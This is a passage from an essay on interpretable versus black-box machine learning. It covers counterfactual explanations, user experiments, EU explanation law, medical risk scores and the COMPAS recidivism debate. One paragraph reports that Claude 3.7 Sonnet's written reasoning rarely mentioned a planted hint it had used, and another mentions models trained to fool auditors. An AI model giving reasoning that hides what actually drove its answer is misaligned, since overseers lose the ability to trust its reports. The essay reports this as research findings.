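A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". It doesn't imitate the black box, so the fidelity argument hardly applies to it. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by running the changed application through it. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defended counterfactuals partly because they help people contest or change a decision without opening the black box.

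Rudin objects that the "smallest" change can differ between people. One applicant may find it easy to pay off $1,000, while another may find that impossible but be able to wait six months, and the database may not record the reason for the difference. Slack and others showed in 2021 that a developer can also train a model whose counterfactuals look fair to an auditor, even though slightly altering applications from one group would produce counterfactuals that require much easier changes.

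Researchers have found similar gaps in language models. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint about the answer that testers had slipped into a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, many of the pruned circuits described earlier followed a different rule from the full model's.

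### Experiments on whether readable models help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 online participants, on what people do with a readable model.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

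In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

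The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and either ignored the number of bedrooms or gave too little weight to the mismatch, so it priced the apartment far too high. The table shows how well people who saw the weights corrected such mistakes, compared with people who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Design | Correction by people who saw the weights |
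|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Message about the unusual layout | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. The results with the warning fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions, which supports Rudin's preference for sparse models. The researchers recommend asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and perhaps hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

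These experiments don't test Rudin's main comparison, because the black-box groups received no post-hoc explanation. The participants were also laypeople who used one kind of model on a task where mistakes had no consequences for them. A doctor who uses the same score every week might learn its weak points.

The researchers did find the flaw by reading the weights. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and invented the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Readable weights may therefore help people who study a model before its release, even if they do not help people who use it case by case. An organisation that relies on users to catch the model's mistakes needs to test whether they do.

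Rudin holds that interpretability is meant to let people decide whether to trust a model. If so, participants' failure to follow the readable model more closely is no objection. Their failure to correct it is more serious, because people who decided well would have trusted it less on the three-bathroom apartment. In HIVE, the image study described earlier, participants also accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions despite seeing its prototypes. A readable model gives people the means to judge it, but they may also need training, time and a prompt to check it.

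### Where Rudin accepts black boxes

The first section mentioned exceptions for low-stakes decisions and for outputs that people can check. Rudin and colleagues also accept a black box when the model is completely reliable and the explanation would be trivial, as when it finds no lesion in a mammogram.

The exception for trivial explanations is narrow, since no real mammogram model is completely reliable. The exception for checkable outputs is much broader. A programmer can run the code that a language model writes, and a mathematician can check its proof. But a lender deciding on a loan can't check a prediction that the borrower will default in two years, and if the lender refuses the loan, it never finds out whether the prediction was right.

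### Two proposals for regulation

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. Regulators could then hold sellers of black boxes accountable if someone found an equally accurate transparent model, and might treat the sale as false advertising.

Such a rule would need to define "same level of performance". As the previous section showed, it can take about 4,000 test cases to detect a gap of one percentage point, so many pairs of models would look equal on a small test. The rule would also have to specify how hard a seller must search for a good interpretable model, because nobody can prove that none exists. A rival might find one a year after a hospital has bought the black box.

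Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This is easier to enforce because organisations would only have to try interpretable methods, without proving that none could match the black box. But a seller could make a brief attempt with CART, report a poor result and claim that the black box is necessary. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this. It would do so only if outsiders could try better methods on the same data, which for medical or credit records would probably require access through a regulator.

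The reporting rule seems the better place to start. It would produce the evidence a regulator needs to decide where a ban makes sense, and leave black boxes available where they are clearly more accurate.

### Secrecy, gaming and investment

Companies that charge for each prediction could lose that income if a few published rules predicted equally well. Rudin calls this a major obstacle and sees no way around it except through policy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects this work to attract academics and charities. A lump sum would pay for the first version, but someone would still have to fund later checks and updates as patients or borrowers change. She accepts that too broad a ban on black boxes could reduce companies' participation where machine learning would benefit society.

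She also argues that secrecy gives companies the wrong incentives, because they profit from a model without facing the consequences of its individual mistakes. She compares them to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Publishing a model makes some mistakes easier to trace, but the company still doesn't face their consequences. Legal liability would address that more directly, and could apply to black boxes too.

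Defenders of secret models worry that people would game a public one. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should measure the quality that matters, so that people raise their scores by improving that quality. For example, an applicant who pays off debt to raise her credit score becomes a safer borrower.

The reply fails for features that merely correlate with risk. Suppose applicants who type their names in capital letters default more often. Once the lender publishes this, they'll stop using capitals and default as often as before. The lender could drop the feature, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Fraud detection is a harder case, because its targets try to avoid it. If a bank publishes that it examines every transfer over $10,000, criminals will send $9,900.

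A model can also be readable without being public. A bank could use a short scoring system to detect fraud, keep it secret from customers, and show it to a regulator. The bank's staff and the regulator could then find mistakes, but customers would still depend on them to do so.

### Explanations under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits such decisions when a contract requires them, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

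A bank can't avoid these rules by buying its scores from another company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

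Rudin complained that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, said it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

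The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

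The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an imitation that uses different features from the real model, so the judgment partly addresses Rudin's concern about fidelity. But the judgment doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable, so a company can keep its black box if it can give a true and understandable account of the decision.

The judgment also limits secrecy. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This resembles the arrangement for the bank's fraud score, except that the customer may also get some of the information.

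Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The list includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, but Article 86 excludes one listed category, critical infrastructure. If a decision significantly affects a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As with the GDPR, the organisation may use a black box.

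It is less clear when this right takes practical effect. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, lists no amendment to Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally already applies.

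But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says that the rules classifying Annex III systems are postponed to December 2027. A company could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk for this purpose. Another amended article exempts high-risk systems already in use when the main rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have separate provisions. Read literally, this article could keep an old hiring model outside Article 86 for years. Until courts or regulators settle these questions, an applicant rejected by an automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR than one rejected by a manager on the system's advice.

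## Medical diagnosis

European law allows hospitals to use black boxes, so each hospital has to decide which kind of model helps its doctors more. With a readable model, a doctor can notice a wrong input, allow for a fact the model lacks, or reject a bad comparison with a past case. Doctors usually can't do any of this with a black box, however well it has been tested. Rudin's group and its clinical partners have built several readable medical models, and the evidence for them ranges from accuracy tests to a small experiment with clinicians.

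### A score for hidden seizures

Many critically ill patients have seizures with no outward signs. Doctors detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording takes a lot of equipment and staff time, so the 2HELPS2B score helps doctors decide which patients need it. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build the score from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients at three American hospitals.

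The score could use at most six features. A history of seizures adds one point. The other five features are patterns in the EEG, such as isolated epileptic discharges, which add one point, and brief bursts of rhythmic discharges, which add two. The score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. A rounded logistic regression under the same limits ranked patients equally well, but its calibration error was 8.9%. Without the limits, a regression with 21 variables reached an AUC of 0.837, about 0.02 higher than the short score.

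Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the finished score on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit they had set for clinical use.

| Points | Predicted risk of seizure | Observed, original patients | Observed, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
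| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |

The score understated the risk for patients with two points in both groups. In RiskSLIM, each point multiplies the odds by the same amount, so the model cannot raise the predicted risk for two points alone. A hospital can correct it by writing 34% on the card.

The score was almost as well calibrated when doctors calculated it from the first hour of recording. Among patients with no points and no seizure in that hour, about 3% had a seizure within 72 hours. Struck and colleagues therefore recommend one hour of monitoring for patients with no points, 12 hours for those with one, and at least 24 hours for the rest.

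An input can also be wrong, because the researchers counted a feature as absent if a patient's file did not mention it. Suppose a file omits an earlier seizure, and the patient's daughter tells a nurse about it. On the card, the seizure adds a point, which raises the risk from 5% to 12% and the recommended monitoring from one hour to 12 hours. A doctor could correct the same entry in a black-box model and run it again, but she is less likely to notice the omission if the model has hundreds of inputs.

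### The score in use

*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas hospital system that added the score to its EEG reports. Average monitoring for patients with no points fell from 22.4 hours to 16.4, still far above the recommended one hour. The paper reports an overall reduction of 22.5% for low-risk patients, which matches the fall from December, the month with the longest average, to February, the month with the shortest. Averaged over all the months before and after the change, the fall is about 16%.

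Most of the low-risk patients whom doctors monitored for more than 24 hours were in intensive care with brain injury after cardiac arrest. Valaparla and colleagues suggest that doctors were using the EEG to judge these patients' chances of recovery, and add that doctors tend to monitor heavily sedated patients for longer. The score has no points for sedation, and the 2020 validation excluded cardiac arrest patients. A doctor can see from the card that sedation is missing and allow for it, but with a black box she might not know whether the estimate already includes it.

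The Texas study doesn't show whether patients fared better. No low-risk patient had a known seizure after monitoring stopped, but without an EEG nobody could have detected a silent one. The study also gives conflicting figures for deaths among the 18 patients with seizures, reporting 11 deaths in one passage and 16% mortality in another.

*Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes for 33 patients in Ecuador who remained barely responsive after sedation ended. Four of the nine patients who scored two or more showed no improvement, compared with one of the other 24. This suggests that the score may predict recovery, but testing whether using it helps patients would require comparing hospitals or patients with and without it.

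### Breast lesions and a radiologist's marks

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet to mammograms, or breast X-rays. The network compares the edge of a lump with 11 prototypes and gives it separate scores for being clear, blurred or spiculated (with radiating spikes). A short formula converts the three scores into a probability of cancer. The network shows its comparisons, so if it classes an edge as spiculated because it matched a prototype to a fold of healthy tissue, a radiologist can see the mistake and disregard the result.

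The researchers started with 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. They excluded two types of edge, including the most common one, which left 516 images. An ordinary ProtoPNet was accurate on held-back images, but its prototypes often matched areas that had nothing to do with the lump. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the edge on 30 images, and the researchers added a penalty to the training objective. In simplified form, it is

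$$\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_{j\in\text{same type}}\lVert m_i\odot A_{ij}\rVert+\sum_{j\in\text{other types}}\lVert A_{ij}\rVert\Bigr).$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is a map of how strongly each part of image $i$ matches prototype $j$. The mask $m_i$ is 0 where the radiologist marked the edge and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying the two maps point by point, written $\odot$, leaves only the matches outside the marks. For an image of a spiculated lump, the penalty grows when a spiculated prototype matches healthy tissue, or when a prototype of another type matches any part of the image. For images without detailed marks, the researchers used a rough outline of the lump instead.

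With the penalty and a change in how the network averages its matches, 94% of the most strongly matched area lay within the lump's outline, up from 51% for the ordinary ProtoPNet. Only 41% lay on the exact parts of the lump's edge that the radiologist had marked, up from 24%.

On 78 test images, the readable network's AUC for edge type was 0.951, compared with 0.947 for a black-box network. Its AUC for cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the black box and 0.91 for radiologists' own estimates, but that test had only 75 images, too few to tell whether the readable network was really worse. Barnett and colleagues measured only the model's own performance and did not test it with doctors. They point out that radiologists recommend a biopsy for any lump with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so they would still recommend one if the estimate changed from 95% to 5%.

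### EEG readers with and without help

The same group did test clinicians in a 2024 *NEJM AI* study. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a prototype network that sorts EEG samples into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. They used 50,697 samples, taken from 2,711 patients and labelled by 124 raters. On average, two raters agreed only 52% of the time. Since many samples fall between two patterns, the network has 15 prototypes for pairs of patterns as well as 30 for single ones.

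The readable network's average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the black box that supplied its starting weights. The researchers call the improvement statistically significant, which is true if every recording counts as independent, but recordings from one patient resemble each other. When the researchers resampled whole patients, the readable network had the higher average AUC in only 77% of resamples, so its advantage could well be due to chance. On samples from another hospital, its AUC was 0.85.

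Eight people then classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved. The average time per sample rose from 25 seconds to 32.

Practice probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The five participants who worked without help first gained 27 percentage points on average, and practice may have inflated their later results. But the three who had help first still gained 20 points, even though any practice would have favoured their unaided attempt. A larger problem is that the screen showed a bar chart of the network's predictions alongside a comparable past EEG, so participants may have copied the tallest bar. A third condition, with the bar chart alone, would show how much the comparison added.

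The researchers also chose samples on which experts largely agreed, whereas clinicians need the most help with ambiguous ones. One participant complained that the system struggled most with finding comparable EEGs, which suggests that people did judge the comparisons. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still have to guess how the network weighs features such as wave height. The study did not measure effects on patients.

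### The portable X-ray machine

In 2018, Zech and others showed that accuracy at one hospital can hide a serious fault. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on two of the systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two, but 0.815 on images from the third. About 34% of the images from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

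The images contained many clues to where they came from. Technicians put metal markers in the corners, and some images showed signs of portable equipment. Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, so those signs are associated with disease even within one hospital.

Zech and others found this fault without a readable model, by testing the network elsewhere and using post-hoc heatmaps. A readable model might have exposed it sooner, since Barnett and colleagues needed no data from a second hospital to see that their first mammogram network was matching irrelevant areas. But about half of the area highlighted in heatmaps of their black box also lay outside the lump, so a post-hoc method could have revealed the problem there too. Prototypes gave them a convenient way to correct the fault once they had found it.

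### Why testing might be enough

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have never had to know why a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works. They rely on evidence that patients benefit. Medicine also has a long history of treatments that were based on convincing theories but harmed people. On London's view, a hospital that chooses an interpretable model over a more accurate black box may be making its patients' health worse to gain only a feeling of understanding.

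London's argument against demanding readability for its own sake is strong, but his comparison between a model and a drug is weaker. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas the pneumonia network's accuracy fell when the hospital changed. London could reply that drugs also work differently in different populations, and that both drugs and models should be tested where doctors will use them. He accepts that a black box should be used only for tasks on which it has been validated.

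Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify individual medical decisions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. When a heatmap highlights part of a lung, doctors tend to assume that the network responded to whatever they would have looked for there.

They mainly object to post-hoc explanation, which Rudin rejects for much the same reason. But the objection also applies to prototypes, since a doctor who sees two matched EEGs may again assume that the model matched them on the medically relevant feature. It doesn't apply to 2HELPS2B, because adding up the points is the whole calculation.

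Supporters of readable models also want testing, so the disagreement is about whether a good test result is sufficient. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, argue for interpretability by design and call for validation on patients from other institutions.

### Choosing embryos

Fertility clinics often create several embryos and have to choose which to transfer, and companies sell neural networks that rank them from images. Afnan and others, including Rudin, argued in 2021 that black-box models are not sufficient for this choice. They raised familiar problems, such as misleading patterns in the training data and the difficulty of finding mistakes. They added that choosing an embryo involves the parents' values, which a black box may misrepresent without anyone noticing, and that it is unclear who is responsible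 for a bad choice.

Suppose a network ranks male embryos slightly higher. A test that counts only pregnancies would not reveal this, and a clinic could end up selecting for sex without anyone having decided to. The clinic could discover the pattern by counting the sexes of the selected embryos, but only if someone thought to check. The best answer to London is that reading a model can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. This works only if the reason for the ranking is visible, and a prototype that responds to an unnoticed correlate of sex would not reveal the bias.

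Afnan and others also wanted randomised trials. Illingworth and others published one in 2024, with 1,066 patients. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% when a deep-learning system chose the embryo and 48.2% when embryologists did. The trial could not rule out that the system was worse by more than five percentage points, the trial's permitted margin. The trial did not test a readable model, so it supports the demand for trials more than the demand for readability.

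### A large trial of an opaque system

The strongest evidence for black-box models comes from breast screening. A 2015 study cited by Barnett and colleagues found that older computer aids, though widely used, had not improved diagnosis. MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång, tested a newer neural network on more than 105,000 women. The network gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image.

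In the 2025 results, screening with the network found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the comparison group, and required 44% fewer readings. The final results, from 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the network and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the network was not meaningfully worse.

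These results are much more direct evidence about patients' health than any available for 2HELPS2B, IAIA-BL or the EEG network, although the trial did not measure deaths. They show that doctors can use an opaque model well if they keep reading the images themselves. The trial did not include a readable network, so it can't show whether one would have done better or worse.

### What regulators ask for

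The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union have called for interpretability in medical AI, as Barnett and colleagues write, but only in a loose sense. In the 2021 document that Barnett and colleagues cite, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts ask developers to consider whether people can interpret a model's outputs, and to judge how well people and the model perform together. In a 2024 follow-up, they ask for information about a model's logic when it is available. Neither document requires a readable model, and the FDA has authorised many devices that use neural networks.

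American law gives some weight to readability. Under a 2016 statute, certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition remains because it is in the statute. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as EEGs, so neither of the prototype networks would qualify, however clearly they showed their comparisons.

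Once its postponed rules take effect, the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A black-box model with good documentation could probably meet this requirement.

### Two more missed cases

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A black box detects 90 of them. A readable model's sensitivity is two percentage points lower, so it detects 88 and misses 12 people instead of 10. Each model raises false alarms for 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 495.

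To make up the difference, doctors would have to catch two more of the readable model's missed cases than they would catch with the black box. That is hard, because the 12 missed cases are among 9,417 people with negative results. If checking the model's reasons takes an extra seven seconds per person, as in the EEG study, checking them for all 9,417 people would add about 18 hours. Doctors who already read every image might do this, but a hospital that bought the model to save reading time would not.

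False alarms are easier to check because there are fewer of them. If doctors reject a tenth of the 495 false alarms because the comparisons are plainly bad, about 50 healthy people avoid further tests. But if doctors also wrongly reject 5% of the 88 correct alarms, they miss about four more people with the disease. Using the readable model would then result in six more missed cases than using the black box, instead of two. The outcome depends on how well doctors tell good reasons from bad ones, which the hospital would have to measure.

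Validation can miss a drop in a model's performance when a disease is rare. Suppose a new scanner lowers a black-box model's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A local test on 1,000 people would include about ten with the disease, and the model would detect about eight of them instead of nine, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The drop would be fairly clear after 10,000 people, but by then the model would have missed about ten more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. If a visible mark on the new scanner's images caused the fault, someone who could read the model might find it before the model was used on any patients.

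## Bail, sentencing and parole

Courts get less information about outcomes than hospitals, which can usually find out later whether a patient had the disease. A court learns only whether the police rearrested the people it released, and nothing about how the people it kept in jail would have behaved. Developers therefore usually train recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that someone will reoffend, to predict arrest, though a few use conviction or a return to prison. If two groups sell drugs equally often but the police patrol one group's streets twice as heavily, that group will have more arrests, and an accurate model of arrests will rate its members as riskier. Nobody could find this problem by reading the model's formula, because it comes from the arrest records.

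At a bail hearing, a judge may use a score to decide whether to release someone before trial. At sentencing, the score can appear in a report on the defendant's background. A parole board may consult one before letting a prisoner out early. Wang, Han and colleagues write in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) that American courts use the scores heavily for bail and parole but much less for sentencing.

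### COMPAS and a model with three rules

Experts at Northpointe, a company now called equivant, designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological theory, without using a standard machine learning algorithm. Its 137-item questionnaire includes questions about the person's criminal record, whether a parent has been to prison, and how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the company labels scores of 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

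The company's guide for practitioners says that the violence score is a weighted sum of two age terms and three subscales, each based on several answers, but the guide does not give the weights. Rudin points out that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published the formula.

For comparison, she presents a rule list that CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida, where courts use COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

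The list is evidence that COMPAS's extra questions add little accuracy, but the list's designers do not want courts to use it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, reject any decision based only on age and criminal history. Anyone who reads the list can see one reason for caution, which is that it predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences.

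### Untrained people against COMPAS

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with people who had little or no legal expertise. They asked each of 400 online participants to read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65%. IEEE Spectrum reported that combining participants' answers about each defendant raised their accuracy to 67%. A formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

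In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to the claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. It said most of the items assess what help a person needs, and the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin and her co-authors later counted up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score. Both figures could be right if equivant counted each subscale as one input, because the published violence formula has five inputs when counted that way. Equivant also took the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works well.

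*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and extended it to three more datasets. (This Lin is not the GOSDT author.) Participants in the original study learned after each guess whether they were right, feedback that judges rarely get. With the same feedback, the new participants were 64% accurate, close to COMPAS's 65%.

The results changed when the task was to predict violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11% of defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. But predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also be right 89% of the time, so accuracy is not very informative here. A better test is how well people rank defendants by risk, which Lin and colleagues examined in another state. Participants received fuller descriptions, and the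 half of defendants they rated riskiest contained 58% of the people who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for LSI-R, a widely used risk checklist, and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression.

These experiments support using statistics instead of unaided judgment, but they don't justify keeping the models secret, because an ordinary logistic regression did at least roughly as well as the commercial tools.

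### Wrong entries

If each of $n$ entries on a form has an independent chance $q$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With the 1% error rate from the discussion of scoring systems, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 5% for a form with five. A fairer figure for COMPAS's violence score is 23%, based on 26 entries. Real mistakes probably cluster, since a clerk who opens the wrong file will get many entries wrong at once, so fewer forms would contain one. Many mistakes also make no difference to the final score.

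A parole board in New York State refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He then found an error in the COMPAS assessment the board had been given. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that he could not get it corrected, because without knowing the weights COMPAS used he could not show how much the error had changed his score. He went back to the board with the same faulty score and argued for release in spite of it, and the board agreed.

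In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) conclude from this case that letting people check their answers is not enough. With a published points table, Rodríguez could have worked out the corrected score himself. They also found people in the Broward data with long records and very low violence scores. One man had 28 prior charges, 11 of them for robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1 out of 10. They suspect staff left out or mistyped part of his record, but cannot check without the formula.

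One wrong entry can do great harm, even on a short form. In 2017, a San Francisco court released a man before trial after staff had understated his criminal history on the Public Safety Assessment, a short public score. Rudin and her co-authors write that he then murdered a bystander.

### Whether COMPAS uses race

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County with their later arrests and accused the tool of bias against black defendants. The argument that followed confused whether COMPAS uses race to calculate a score with whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

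ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a regression that predicted COMPAS scores from race, age, criminal history and other factors. Black defendants had higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants. But the regression assumed that the effect of age was linear, and Rudin, Wang and Coker found evidence that it is nonlinear.

The researchers could not see the formula, so they looked at the lowest score at each age. The people with those scores mostly had no criminal history, so the researchers assumed that age alone explained their scores. In their reconstruction, the raw score for general reoffending falls by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. A straight line fitted to this curve is too low for the youngest defendants. The median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants,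 so the regression could wrongly attribute part of the effect of youth to race.

The researchers then subtracted the age curve and predicted the rest of the score with and without race. For boosted trees, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends on race weakly at most. All four methods they tried were slightly more accurate with race, so a small effect remains possible, perhaps through questions about work or education.

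If Northpointe had published its formula, most of this detective work would have been unnecessary, because anyone could have checked whether race was an input and how many points the questions about work added. Northpointe replied that its guide was informal and was not meant to cover "appropriate variable transformations", which suggests that the age term is indeed a curve.

### Whether the mistakes fall unequally

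ProPublica's other finding did not depend on the regression. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the charge of bias, arguing that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's conclusion, which they blamed on faulty statistics.

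Both sides' figures can be correct. Let $p$ be the share of a group that the police rearrest, $v$ the share of people rated high-risk who are rearrested, and $t$ the share of rearrested people whom the score had rated high-risk. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of the others whom it rated high-risk, is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000, 60% of the people a score flags are rearrested ($v$) and 60% of the people rearrested were flagged ($t$), but the police rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. In the first group, the score correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false alarm rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a rate of 17%. Although flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, a person who is not rearrested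 is more than twice as likely to have been flagged in the first. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this relation in 2017. Unless rearrest rates are equal or the score makes no mistakes, no formula can equalise $v$, $t$ and the false alarm rate across both groups.

A readable formula does not remove the conflict between kinds of equality or show which kind matters most. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false alarm rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants, and its miss rate among those rearrested was about ten points higher for white defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps. Everyone can see that the age rule's gaps arise because the black defendants were younger, and people can then argue about whether a court should count youth against someone.

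### How simplifying can create inequity

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argued in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that keeping a model short can make it unfair. They consider a disadvantaged group whose members' cases more often include unfavorable facts, and assume that group membership adds no information once all those facts are known.

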